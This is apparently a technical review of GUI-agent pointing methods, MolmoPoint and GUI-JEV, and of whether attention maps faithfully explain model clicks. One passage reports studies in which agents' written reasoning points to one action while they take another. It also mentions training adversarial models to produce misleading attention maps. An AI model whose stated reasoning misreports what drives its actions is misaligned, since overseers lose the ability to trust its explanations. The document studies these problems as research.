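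MolmoPoint adds one more key to the list, a learned vector that belongs to no patch. Clark and colleagues call it the no-more-points class. If this key scores 2 in this example, it gets a value of 0.92 and the best patch gets 0.05. When the model selects this key, the software blocks further pointing.

The option exists because MolmoPoint also answers requests such as "point to every plate", which need a list of points and a way to end it. Clark and colleagues tested the option with a shorter training run on image and video data. They define overcounting as producing more than 10 points and at least twice the true number. On a benchmark that asks for counts of objects and events in videos, the model overcounted in 3.6% of cases with the option and 10.3% without it. Removing the option also lowered the share of exactly correct counts from 36.6% to 32.8%, and of nearly correct ones from 58.0%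 to 52.3%. (The published table labels these two columns the other way round, but nearly correct counts include the exact ones, so they cannot be rarer.) On photographs, removing the option made little difference.

MolmoPoint sometimes makes the opposite mistake and misses one object among many similar ones, such as one plate on a crowded table. Clark and colleagues blame these off-by-one errors for MolmoPoint scoring 0.8 and 0.9 points below Molmo2 on two image-counting benchmarks.

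The order of the points may contribute. The software makes MolmoPoint select patches in the order they appear in its input, so it cannot go back to an object it has skipped. When Clark and colleagues trained a version without this constraint, the score on PointBench, a test of pointing in photographs, rose from 67.8% to 71.2%, but the share of exact counts in video fell from 36.6% to 24.4%. They suggest that a free order lets the model start with the easiest points.

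For a GUI agent, the more interesting use of such an option would be to decline a click, for example on OSWorld-G's impossible instructions. The model could put most of its weight on "none of these", and the software could then report that the target is missing instead of clicking the highest-scoring patch. The patch values would add up to less than one, and the remainder would be the model's estimate of the probability that there is nothing to click.

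MolmoPoint has a mechanism that could let it decline to point when the target is absent, but it wasn't trained to do so. It learns to end a list of points with the no-more-points class, which doesn't teach it to recognize that a target was never there. In the GUI training data, a language model wrote the instructions for elements that exist on the screen, so the first PATCH token always has a real target. The model card for Ai2's *MolmoPoint-GUI-8B*, the version for screenshots, accordingly describes it as outputting a single point. Clark and colleagues do not report a refusal rate.

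Teaching the model to decline would require training examples with missing targets, in which the option is the correct answer to the first PATCH token. It would also require a threshold for how much weight on the option should stop a click. If the threshold were too low, the agent would refuse instructions it could have carried out. Other training methods can also discourage refusal. In PointRL, an empty list of points is invalid and earns no reward, so the model has no incentive to decline.

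### The same screenshots, two output methods

Ai2 built a synthetic data set, MolmoPoint-GUISyn, to train the GUI version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote web code that imitates desktop, web and phone screens, and a browser tool extracted the box around every visible element. A language model then wrote five instructions for each element. The data set has about 36,000 screenshots with two million labelled points, and cost roughly 20 cents per screenshot.

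Clark and colleagues fine-tuned MolmoPoint-8B on this data to make MolmoPoint-GUI-8B. They fine-tuned Molmo2-8B on the same data to make Molmo2-GUI-8B, which writes text coordinates. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Output | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | Text | 89.5 | 30.4 | 54.1 |
| MolmoPoint-8B | Patches | 89.8 | 36.4 | 54.9 |
| Molmo2-GUI-8B | Text | 88.8 | 52.3 | 66.1 |
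| MolmoPoint-GUI-8B | Patches | 93.4 | 60.2 | 70.0 |

After GUI training, patch selection leads by 4.6 points on ScreenSpot-v2, 7.9 on ScreenSpot-Pro and 3.9 on OSWorld-G. The lead on ScreenSpot-Pro amounts to about 125 of its 1,581 targets. (The paper's text gives a gap of "over 5 points" in one place and "2 to 9" in another. The 9 matches a version of MolmoPoint-GUI-8B that received more image crops at test time and scored 61.1%.)

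Before GUI training, MolmoPoint and Molmo2 scored almost the same on ScreenSpot-v2 and OSWorld-G, and MolmoPoint led by six points on ScreenSpot-Pro. Training on the GUI data raised both models' scores on the two harder benchmarks, ScreenSpot-Pro and OSWorld-G. On ScreenSpot-v2, it raised MolmoPoint's score by 3.6 points and slightly lowered Molmo2's.

The coordinate baseline is much stronger here than in GUI-Actor's test. Molmo2-GUI-8B scores 52.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which is higher than every GUI-Actor result and close to the 52.7% that Clark and colleagues list for Qwen3-VL-8B, a good general-purpose model of the same size. A lead of about eight points over this baseline is better evidence for patch selection than a 25-point lead over a weak one.

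### What else differs between the two models

*MolmoPoint* (2026), Ai2's announcement, describes the way the models point as "the only difference" between them. The two models were trained on the same GUI data, but they started from different base models. In the main fine-tuning stage, MolmoPoint-8B was trained on about 8% fewer examples than Molmo2-8B, and image pointing made up 7.0% of the mixture instead of 9.1%. Together, these reductions gave it about 30% less training on image pointing. Ai2 reduced this training because it had found that MolmoPoint-8B learned the task faster. These differences should favour the coordinate model.

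MolmoPoint-8B was also trained on new video-tracking data that Molmo2-8B did not have. Tracking objects in video has little in common with clicking toolbar icons, so the extra data probably explains little of the gap on screenshots.

Image resolution is a more serious uncertainty. Clark and colleagues trained MolmoPoint-GUI-8B with up to 48 crops per screenshot but give no crop limit for Molmo2-GUI-8B. If the baseline used fewer crops, it processed large screenshots in less detail, which would account for part of the gap on ScreenSpot-Pro.

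In a more tightly controlled comparison on video, Clark and colleagues trained two models for 5,000 steps on the same tracking data, one with the special tokens and one with text coordinates. The special tokens raised the F1 score from 54.7 to 59.3. F1 combines the share of predicted points that are correct with the share of true objects found. On a video-pointing test, however, MolmoPoint-8B scored lower than Molmo2-8B, 36.2 to 38.4.

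The results are good evidence that selecting patches produces more accurate clicks than writing text coordinates when the models are otherwise similar. But Clark and colleagues did not test a version with only the PATCH token, so the gain could come from matching the instruction to patches, from the two refinement steps or from both.

The output method also matters less than the data. GUI training added 21.9 points to the coordinate model's ScreenSpot-Pro score and 23.8 to MolmoPoint's, about three times the gap between the two models. Two coordinate models of the same size, UI-Venus-1.5-8B and MAI-UI-8B, score 68.4% and 65.8%, well above MolmoPoint-GUI-8B. Clark and colleagues attribute these higher scores to large proprietary data sets and reinforcement learning.

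### Learning from fewer examples

GUI-Actor argues that learning to output coordinates as text takes a lot of data. Clark and colleagues tested this on a model that could describe images but not point. They trained one version to write text coordinates and another to select patches, using the same small sets of pointing examples. They went through each set six times so that both versions learned as much as they could from it.

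With very few training examples, MolmoPoint did worse than the text-coordinate model, probably because its new layers are trained from scratch. With 8,192 examples, less than 2% of the close to half a million in the full pointing data set, it was about 20 F1 points ahead. MolmoPoint also reached its best pointing performance sooner during full pre-training.

The advantage seems to shrink as the data grows. After full training, MolmoPoint-8B scores 89.2 F1 on PixMo-Points, a test of pointing in photographs, and Molmo2-8B scores 85.2. Coordinate models can evidently learn most of how digits map to positions in the image, but they need many more examples. A developer with a small data set for an unusual program would gain more from patch selection than a company with millions of labelled screens would, although Clark and colleagues did not run the small-data test on screenshots.

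In Ai2's *Molmo learns to point and act* (2026), research lead Chris Clark recalls that pointing often fell short of expectations when the team trained Molmo and Molmo2. He expects easier pointing to reduce the need to tune the data mixture.

### More image crops than in training

Using more crops gives the model a more detailed view of a large screenshot. Clark and colleagues raised the limit to 64 at test time, above the 48 used to train MolmoPoint-GUI-8B. That model's ScreenSpot-Pro score rose from 60.2% to 61.1%, and MolmoPoint-8B's rose from 36.4% to 39.4%. The scores of models that output coordinates as text dropped below 10%.

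Molmo2 writes coordinates as fractions of the image's width and height. Changing the number of crops therefore leaves the correct text answer the same, but it changes the number and arrangement of the patches from which the model has to work out those fractions. Clark and colleagues suspect that the coordinate models have not learned to convert the longer list of patches into positions.

MolmoPoint does not have to learn this conversion, because the model selects a patch and the software looks up where that patch lies on the screenshot. More crops give the model more patches to compare, but it compares them in the same way. This supports GUI-Actor's claim that patch scoring generalises better to new resolutions, and the models compared here are far more similar than those in GUI-Actor's table.

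The collapse happened when the number of crops exceeded what the models had learned to handle. Training can extend that range, so the result does not mean that text coordinates fail on large screens in general. Molmo2's training used up to 24 crops instead of eight for 30% of the images with pointing labels, so that pointing would work at high resolution. Going beyond the training limit also improved MolmoPoint-GUI-8B's score by only 0.9 points, or about 14 targets.

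### A point is not a reason

Clark describes pointing as useful for interpretability because a model can show the user where to look. Text coordinates can do this too, since the software can draw a dot at the position Molmo2 writes to show where the model is about to click. MolmoPoint's patch distribution also provides the alternative patches and their values, which a single written position does not.

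Clark and colleagues did not test whether this extra information explains the choice, for example by changing part of a screenshot to see whether the highlighted patches were the ones that mattered.

The patch distribution also covers only part of MolmoPoint's decision, the choice of which 28-pixel square to click. SUBPATCH and LOCATION determine where in that square the click lands. If the model selects the right patch but the wrong cell, the heat map will highlight the button even though the click may miss it.

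## GUI-JEV: choosing actions and patches in one pass without written reasoning

GUI-Actor selects a patch instead of writing coordinates, but still writes the rest of the command as text. In *GUI-JEV*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) remove that text too. Their model, released in November 2026, processes the instruction and screenshot once and chooses up to four actions, without writing any reasoning first. They argue that clicks, scrolls and key presses come from a short fixed list, so a model can save time by choosing among them directly instead of writing them out.

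GUI-JEV is named after Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that picks from a list of supplied options in a single pass. GUI-JEV uses the same approach, but its backbone is Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters and uses about three billion of them for each token.

### Four slots and a length marker

The software adds five learned markers after the instruction, the history of earlier actions and the current screenshot. Four markers are action slots and the fifth sets the length. The backbone computes a hidden state for each, and small added heads turn these into actions:

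1. The length head picks a number from 1 to 4, and the software uses that many slots.
2. For each slot in use, the action head picks one of 13 operations, such as click, drag, scroll, press a key, wait or end the task.
3. Other heads pick the details from fixed lists, which include 192 keys and key combinations and 82 scroll amounts.
4. If the operation needs a position, a pointer selects a patch and an offset head selects a point inside it.

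For example, if the task were to put an invoice in a folder, the length head would output 2. The first slot would move the mouse to the invoice, and the second would drag the invoice to the folder. Each slot has its own patch distribution, so an observer would see one map that peaks on the invoice and another that peaks on the folder. The software carries out both actions before it takes a new screenshot.

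The model does not feed the choice made for one slot into the next. If two files have to go into the folder in either order, the maps for the slots that start the two drags may each have equal peaks on both files. Each slot takes its own maximum, so both could pick the same file. Information can pass between the markers inside the backbone, and training can teach the slots to differ, but a model that writes its actions one after another can condition the second choice on the first.

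### From a slot to a pixel

The pointer is the same kind of attention as in GUI-Actor. For slot $i$ and patch $j$,

$$p_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{\bar{q}_i \cdot \bar{k}_j}{\sqrt{512}}\right), \qquad j_i^{\star} = \arg\max_j p_{ij}$$

where $\bar{q}_i$ is a query computed from the slot's hidden state, $\bar{k}_j$ is a key computed from the patch's hidden state, and both have length 512. All four slots share the same pointer weights. Screenshots from earlier steps can influence the hidden states, but only patches of the current one are candidates.

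GUI-JEV's keys probably contain information about the instruction, unlike those of GUI-Actor and MolmoPoint. Its input appears to place the instruction before the screenshot, so the patches' hidden states can incorporate it. The key for a gear icon may then already reflect that the user asked for settings, in which case part of the matching happens before the pointer makes any comparison.

The offset head takes the hidden states of the slot and the chosen patch and picks one of 64 subcells, arranged 8 by 8. For a patch in column $c$ and row $r$ of a grid $G_w$ patches wide and $G_h$ high, and a subcell in column $u$ and row $v$ (all counted from zero), the click is at

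$$x = 1000 \cdot \frac{c + (u + \frac{1}{2})/8}{G_w}, \qquad y = 1000 \cdot \frac{r + (v + \frac{1}{2})/8}{G_h}$$

rounded to whole numbers and kept between 0 and 999. On a grid 60 patches wide and 34 high, take column 22 with subcell 5, and row 10 with subcell 2:

$$x = 1000 \cdot \frac{22.6875}{60} = 378.1 \rightarrow 378, \qquad y = 1000 \cdot \frac{10.3125}{34} = 303.3 \rightarrow 303$$

If the image is 1,920 pixels wide, each patch on this grid covers 32 pixels and each subcell four, slightly finer than MolmoPoint's cells.

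Dong and colleagues measured what the offset adds by making the subcells coarser while keeping the trained model and its chosen patches fixed. The table shows accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro in per cent.

| Subcells per patch | 1 (patch centre) | 2 × 2 | 4 × 4 | 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40.54 | 66.67 | 76.53 | 79.95 |

For the smallest quarter of the targets, accuracy rises from 16.16% at the patch centre to 60.10% with the full offset. The patch distribution is identical in every column, so about half of the correct clicks on this benchmark depend on the choice of offset, which the heat map does not show. A model without an offset head might do better than this test suggests, because it can reach points away from the patch centre in other ways, as GUI-Actor does.

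### A label that spreads to the neighbours

The pointer's training label is a Gaussian, with a spread of one patch, over the patch that contains the annotated point and that patch's immediate neighbours. If all eight surrounding patches count as neighbours, the target patch gets 0.20, the four that share an edge with it get 0.12 each, and the four at the corners get 0.08 each.

GUI-JEV's label ignores the target's size, unlike the labels in GUI-Actor and V2P. If the map matched the label perfectly, a button covering all nine patches would have a region mass of 1.00, while a small icon inside the middle patch would have 0.20, with the other 80% on patches that don't contain it. V2P adds a loss to suppress such attention. A low peak in GUI-JEV's map is therefore partly due to the label and doesn't by itself indicate low confidence.

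The spread reduces the training penalty for near misses, which may help the pointer learn. At test time, choosing a nearby patch can still make the click miss its target, because the offset head, like MolmoPoint's later tokens, cannot move the click out of the chosen patch.

### Good at clicking, weaker at whole tasks

Dong and colleagues tested GUI-JEV on three grounding benchmarks and two sets of complete desktop tasks, in which a program checks the result. OSWorld-Verified covers general computer use. OSWorld-JEV, the team's own set, has 129 tasks that can be done without typing, such as sorting files or changing settings. The table gives the results in per cent.

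| Model | Parameters | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld-JEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-JEV | 35B | 97.72 | 79.95 | 75.58 | 62.33 | 48.84 |
| Qwen3.5-35B (base model) | 35B | 95.20 | 67.40 | 64.50 | 39.10 | 19.40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B | 96.23 | 74.89 | 66.84 | 60.11 | 53.50 |
| Qwen-CUA | 397B | 73.98 | 42.19 | 65.07 | 63.40 | 43.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2,400B | 92.77 | 73.43 | 77.48 | 77.84 | 78.29 |

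Qwen3.8-Max has nearly 70 times as many parameters as GUI-JEV but scores 5.0 points lower on ScreenSpot-v2 and 6.5 points lower on ScreenSpot-Pro. Qwen3.8-Max leads by 1.9 points on OSWorld-G, 15.5 on OSWorld-Verified and 29.5 on OSWorld-JEV. GUI-JEV is very good at finding a described element but much worse at working out over many steps which element it needs.

The OSWorld-Verified score also depends partly on another model. When GUI-JEV selects the "type" operation, it calls OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to write the text. GUI-JEV still chooses every action and its order, but the text may be a spreadsheet formula or search query that takes some reasoning to write. Dong and colleagues don't report how the score changes when a weaker model writes the text.

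GUI-JEV ran on OSWorld-JEV with its writer turned off, while most of the other models could type. It took 1.65 seconds per step, compared with 7.09 for Qwen-CUA, a model trained specifically for computer use. GUI-JEV completed 63 of the 129 tasks and Qwen-CUA completed 56. That lead came entirely from the 18 shopping tasks, of which GUI-JEV completed 14 and Qwen-CUA two. Qwen-CUA completed 54 of the other 111 tasks and GUI-JEV completed 49. GUI-JEV completed none of the 12 image and video editing tasks. It had also trained on about 100,000 examples of tasks that need no typing, produced by the team's own pipeline, which is an advantage on a benchmark of such tasks.

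The scores for the other models depend heavily on how the team ran them. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), written by that model's developers, reports a score of 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified, nearly 23 points higher than the one in the table. For GUI-JEV's base model, Qwen reports 68.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro, close to the table's figure, but 54.5% on OSWorld-Verified, where the table has 39.10%. Using Qwen's figure reduces GUI-JEV's OSWorld-Verified gain over its base model from 23 points to eight. The grounding comparison with the base model looks reliable, but the multi-step comparisons could change considerably under another setup.

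### Where the gain over the base model comes from

GUI-JEV scores 12.6 points more than its base model on ScreenSpot-Pro, and it is tempting to credit the pointer. But the training changed too. It had three stages, all with the vision encoder frozen:

1. The first taught only the pointer and offset in the first slot, from about two million grounding examples.
2. The second added demonstrations of general computer use, with action blocks of up to four steps, and repeated some of the grounding examples.
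3. The third added the 100,000 type-free examples and again mixed in earlier data.

| After stage | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.65 | 57.24 | 68.26 | – |
| 2 | 97.56 | 75.77 | 72.16 | 61.22 |
| 3 | 97.72 | 79.95 | 75.58 | 62.33 |

After first-stage training on two million examples, the model with the pointer scored ten points lower than the base model on ScreenSpot-Pro, slightly lower on ScreenSpot-v2, and about four points higher on OSWorld-G. The new output method beat the old one on ScreenSpot-Pro's small targets only after the second stage added 18.5 points.

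Dong and colleagues credit general GUI training with strengthening the grounding. That may be right, but the second stage also trained the pointer further on the original examples, and they did not train a version that continued the first stage for as long. The pointer, the grounding data and the later stages all differ between GUI-JEV and its base model, so comparing the two cannot separate their effects. Training the same backbone to write coordinates from the same data, as Ai2 did for its MolmoPoint baseline, would help isolate the pointer's effect.

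### What is left for an observer

GUI-JEV doesn't write out its reasoning. An agent that does might note, before clicking the second laptop in a list, that the first has too little memory, and a user could check that against the screen. With GUI-JEV, an observer gets a patch distribution for each slot, plus the probabilities from the heads that choose the length, operation, details and offset. These show that the model chose the second laptop, and perhaps that the first was close behind, but not whether memory affected the choice.

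The team produced the type-free demonstrations by using one language model as both a teacher, which chose the actions, and a supervisor, which checked progress and proposed corrections. They left the teacher's reasoning and the supervisor's advice out of the training data, so GUI-JEV learned to copy only the actions.

How much GUI-JEV loses by skipping written reasoning depends on how reliable that reasoning is. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) requires a faithful step to depend on the screen and the instruction, and to match the intent in the agent's written reasoning. Agents' actions often don't match their reasoning. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in phone agents. In more than 10% of steps, even models with 72 billion parameters took a wrong action although their reasoning pointed to the correct one. In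 other steps, the action was right but the reasoning pointed to a different one. Another model judged which action the reasoning implied, so some of these mismatches may be that model's mistakes. GUI-JEV writes no reasoning, so it can't produce such mismatches, but users also lose a warning sign, since a mismatch can alert them that something has gone wrong.

The list of keys contains duplicates under different spellings, such as "pagedown" and "page_down". The model treats each spelling as a separate option, which splits the key's probability between them. If it gives 0.35 to "pagedown", 0.25 to "page_down" and 0.40 to "end", the software presses End, although Page Down has a combined probability of 0.60.

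Writing out reasoning also helps a model decide. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the original Jev on text, sorting real decision problems by whether a reference language model could solve them in one pass. Jev solved 97.5% of the problems that the reference model could solve this way, and 74% of those for which the reference model had to write out intermediate steps. Jev was also poor at keeping track of changes. When a question depended on 16 updates to one person's records, mixed in with other people's, its accuracy was between 53% and 80%, although it could find each update when asked about it separately.

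GUI-JEV is a different model with a different task, so these numbers don't carry over directly. But it shows a similar weakness, doing well when one instruction describes one element and falling behind when a task involves many steps. Lack of reasoning can't fully explain this, because its base model, which writes out reasoning by default according to Qwen, did far worse on OSWorld-JEV.

### Later slots and an old screenshot

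All four slots use the screenshot from before the first action. This is harmless for the invoice and the folder, which are both visible from the start. It is riskier if the first slot opens a menu and the second clicks an item in it. The item isn't on the screenshot yet, so the pointer has to select the patch where the item will appear. The map for that slot might highlight a blank part of a document, which would look like a mistake even if the click were correct.

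The length head can let the model avoid this by ending the block early and getting a new screenshot. Dong and colleagues don't report how often the model does so, or how GUI-JEV performs when limited to one action at a time. Their method of checking demonstrations may also favour predictable screens. They kept a demonstration only if replaying the same actions unchanged on a fresh desktop completed the task again. Such data contains few cases where an unexpected dialog would receive the planned second click.

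Other agents also face this problem. *Qwen-CUA* notes that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 can send several actions in one turn, and *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) points out that most agents don't update a decision if the screen changes while they are computing it. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an average delay of 6.51 seconds between observation and action on OSWorld. GUI-JEV's speed shortens that delay for the first action in a block, but however fast the model runs, the agent's earlier actions change the screen before the later ones are carried out.

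The probabilities don't help here, because the model computes them before the screen changes. A slot can assign 95% probability to the right button, and the click can still land on a dialog that has since covered it. Yang and colleagues found a similar problem when Jev was given out-of-date text. They evaluated its confidence with AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. AUROC was 0.83 for errors that Jev made by itself, but 0.53, barely better than chance, for errors that came from an outdated summary in its input.

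A check just before each action would catch some of these cases. Su and colleagues built a small model that monitors the screen and cancels a pending click if its target has disappeared or is covered. Running such a check between GUI-JEV's slots would make the agent slightly slower, but it would leave a record of why the agent stopped.

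## Whether a map that decides the click also explains it

GUI-JEV writes no reasoning, so its patch distributions are most of the evidence an observer has about why it clicks where it does. How much they explain depends partly on whether mixing attention explains the output of text models, a question researchers began disputing in 2019.

### The dispute over attention in text models

When *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) was published, many papers presented attention weights as a guide to which words were responsible for a model's output. Jain and Wallace tested this on models that classify text, answer questions or compare sentences. Their main model uses a BiLSTM, a network that processes a text in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. Attention takes a weighted average of these hidden states, and a final layer turns the average into an answer,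 such as the probability that a film review is positive.

If the attention weights explain the model's answer, changing the weights should change the answer. For each input, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled the weights 100 times, kept the hidden states fixed and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative review, the attention map highlighted the word "waste", and the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of only 0.006.

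They also searched for adversarial attention weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but change the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For the same review, they found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and still gave an output of 0.01. The two words can't both be the main reason for the answer. The search succeeded for a large share of inputs, with some exceptions. For example, when a model detected diabetes from a few telltale words in a patient's record, moving the weights off those words changed the answer.

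In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that no trained model had produced these adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each input, bypassing the layers that normally compute them. An average film review in the data has 179 words, so many different weightings can produce the same single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

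"Attention is not not Explanation" tested whether the models needed attention by making every weight equal. The F1 score hardly changed on a news-sorting task (0.964 to 0.960), but fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on a diabetes task. If equal weights work just as well, shuffling the weights is an uninformative test, because the choice of weights matters little.

Next, they trained a single adversarial model to match the original's predictions on every input while attending to different words. This is harder than adjusting the attention weights separately for each input, but on film reviews one such model had an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. Its attention weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.615, out of a maximum of 0.69.

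The adversarial weights were also less useful when Wiegreffe and Pinter gave both sets of weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, the network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones. The original weights had evidently picked out informative words. On one of the four datasets, however, the adversarial weights worked as well as the originals.

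This reply is weaker than its title suggests. Training can produce misleading weights when it aims for them, even if ordinary training may not. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and they accepted that their own adversarial models are a warning to anyone who wants the latter.

A model can also produce opposite results with similar attention. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model told not to use a certain word. The model's attention to the forbidden word in the instruction averaged 0.012 when it avoided the word and 0.011 when it used it.

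### What a test of faithfulness assumes

Nobody can directly observe the reasoning that a faithful explanation should report, so every test of faithfulness relies on an assumption about it. Jacovi and Goldberg found three in the literature:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar.
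- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

Jacovi and Goldberg link Jain and Wallace's tests to the assumption about similar inputs, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial model to the assumption about two models. Heat maps need the assumption about independent parts because they give each part of the input its own value. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse any of the three assumptions, and the one about two models is a problem for click maps.

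### Shuffling the weights of an action head

Nobody appears to have published Jain and Wallace's shuffling test for an action head, but shuffling the attention values would almost always move the click. In the strip of six patches that illustrated GUI-Actor's calculation, the third and fourth patches each had a value of 0.42, and the click fell on the border between them. Those two values can occupy 15 pairs of patches, and only one pair leaves the click where it was. On a screen with 2,691 patches, a random shuffle returns the highest value to its original patch about once in 2,691 times.

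An action head therefore passes the test that the BiLSTM often failed, but only because the software takes the click from the map, so moving the weights moves the click. Swapping a classifier's probabilities for "cat" and "dog" would likewise change its answer without explaining it. Passing the test confirms that the map shows where the model clicks, but provides no evidence of why it clicks there.

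Jain and Wallace's search for adversarial weights, which change the attention map but not the output, would still succeed with some action heads. MolmoPoint and GUI-JEV choose the patch with the highest value. Suppose one map puts all its weight on the clicked patch, and another puts 0.02 there and 0.01 on each of 98 others. Both maps select the same patch, although their Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.64 out of a maximum of 0.69. The fainter highlights show which patches came close, but their exact values don't affect the choice as long as they stay below the peak.

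### Advantages over ordinary attention

A patch distribution still has advantages as an explanation because it directly determines the click, at least in systems without a verifier or an offset step. Moving the peak of a GUI-Actor map to a different button changes the click, whereas a BiLSTM's attention map can be altered to highlight "was" instead of "waste" without changing the answer.

When the map decides the click, the analyst also doesn't choose which layers or heads to use. Qwen2.5-VL-3B computes 576 attention maps for every token, and an analyst who wants to illustrate a written coordinate has to select or combine some of them. *ConClick* learns a weight for every head in every layer and combines their attention into a score for each region of the screen. Its training pushes the target's score above that of a plausible wrong element, but the model still writes its click as coordinates,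 so the click can land outside the highest-scoring region. GUI-AIMA also combines heads by a formula, but its click comes from the combined map, so an analyst can't change the formula to get a more convincing map without changing what the agent does.

Ordinary attention can also mislead about whether a region supports an answer or counts against it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, removed the part of the input with the most attention and measured the model's confidence in its original answer. Confidence should have fallen if that part had supported the answer, but on VQA 2.0, a set of questions about photographs, it rose in 40% of cases. Pointing attention does not have this problem, because raising a patch's score always makes the model more likely to choose that patch.

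There is also some evidence that supervised attention can more closely match what drives a prediction. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* trained a text model to judge whether one thing helps or harms another. People marked the important words, such as "hurt" in "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare", and a KL loss trained the attention weights to match a target that gave each marked word equal weight. GUI-Actor's loss does the same with patches.

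To test faithfulness, the researchers masked each word in turn to find the one whose removal most reduced the model's confidence, then checked where that word ranked by attention. On correct predictions, its average rank was 8.46 without supervision and 2.02 with it. On wrong predictions, the average rank improved from 8.71 to 2.68. Supervision with marked words for just 100 examples brought the average rank on correct predictions down to 2.06.

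This result came from a dataset whose marked passages averaged fewer than two words. On the other dataset, where people preferred the trained maps but the maps were unfaithful, the passages averaged more than four words, and the most influential word came about 17th in the ranking. The researchers suspect that the longer passages included words the model didn't need.

The favourable result only partly applies to GUI models. The people who marked "hurt" were marking evidence for an answer, but a box around a button marks the answer itself. For the instruction "click the button above 'Email'", the evidence includes the word "Email", but the box covers only the button, so a map that matches the box perfectly gives that word no weight.

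### Two models with the same map

Suppose a toolbar has a "Save" button at the top left and a "Print" button next to it. Given the instruction "save the document", one model looks for the word "Save". Another has learned that saving usually means clicking the top-left button. Both put 90% of their patch distribution on the same button, so their maps look identical. Swapping the two buttons reveals the difference:

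| Screen | Position of "Save" | Model that uses the word | Model that uses the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Top left | Clicks "Save" | Clicks "Save" |
| Buttons swapped | Second from left | Clicks "Save" | Clicks "Print" |

The two models make the same predictions but reason differently, at least on the original screen. Matching predictions are better evidence of matching reasoning when the comparison covers many screens, including some with buttons in unusual places. Neither a single map nor a benchmark that uses each screenshot only once, in its usual layout, can distinguish the two models.

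Real models show signs of both behaviors. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested three seven-billion-parameter models on 390 steps from saved web pages. They changed the pages in several ways, such as setting the browser zoom to 70%, and checked whether each model still hit the target.

At 70% zoom, 485 clicks went from right to wrong and 241 from wrong to right, across all the models and settings. Accuracy fell by three to eight percentage points. Some clicks landed on whatever was now at the target's old position, as the position-based model's clicks would. In other failures, models followed matching text too closely. One clicked the label "First Name" instead of the input field below it.

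Another version of the pages had the buttons shuffled and restyled. This changed whether the click was correct in 14.9% of cases, but overall accuracy barely moved because 378 clicks became incorrect and 320 became correct. Since the style changed along with the order, the result can't show how much position alone mattered.

Accuracy fell much more when instructions described a target by its neighbours. On the unchanged pages, UI-TARS-1.5 hit 91.0% of targets when the instruction named them directly and 35.0% when it described them as, for example, the button above another element. These figures show that position and matching text are realistic shortcuts for a GUI model to learn, but they are not evidence about action heads, because all three models write coordinates.

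The reason for a click matters most when the click is wrong. *ConClick* examined the errors of ten models, including GUI-Actor-7B and V2P-7B. Across five datasets, 74% to 89% of the typical model's wrong clicks landed on another interface element, compared with 23% to 39% of random clicks. When at least two models failed on the same example, several of them chose the same wrong element in 55% to 79% of cases. This suggests that some of the same cues mislead different models. A map from GUI-Actor would show which element attracted the click, but not whether the cause was its wording, shape or position.

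### Evidence that has moved to another patch

By the time the action head compares vectors, each patch's vector contains information from other patches. The evidence for a click may therefore lie outside the highlighted area, although a heat map can lead people to assume it lies under the highlight.

Jain and Wallace suspected that this kind of mixing caused much of the trouble with using attention as an explanation in text models. A BiLSTM's hidden state for the word "was" can carry information from the whole film review. They correlated attention with a standard measure of each word's influence, where 1 means perfect agreement. On film reviews, the correlation was about 0.37 for the BiLSTM and about 0.65 for a simple model that processes each word separately before averaging.

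Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, tested the idea by reducing the mixing. During training, they penalised the BiLSTM when a word's hidden state moved far from the vector for the word itself. On film reviews, the F1 score fell slightly, from 88.3% to 87.1%, but the attention weights mattered much more. Shuffling them lowered the ordinary model's score by 13.4 points and the penalised model's by 43.3.

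They also passed each word's hidden state through the final layer by itself. If only a few words in a news article reveal its topic, most words should give a probability near 0.5. In the ordinary model, the average was 0.89, so nearly every word's hidden state already contained the answer. The penalty lowered the average to 0.62.

Adding layers seemed to make the mixing worse. When the ordinary model had three layers instead of one, shuffling lowered its score on film reviews by only 1.4 points. Tutek and Šnajder treat this result as preliminary, and recurrent networks differ from transformers. But GUI models have dozens of layers in which patches can exchange information, so each patch vector is unlikely to describe only its own 28-by-28-pixel square.

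GUI-Actor's self-attention layer can pass information about a wide button's label to a blank patch elsewhere on the button. The attention map may then peak on the blank patch, even though the model identified the button by its label.

A common test of a heat map is to erase the highlighted part of the input and see whether the output changes. With an action head, the result depends on when the part is erased. Deleting the winning patch's vector just before the pointer scores the patches forces the model to pick another patch, so the result is as predictable as it is with shuffling.

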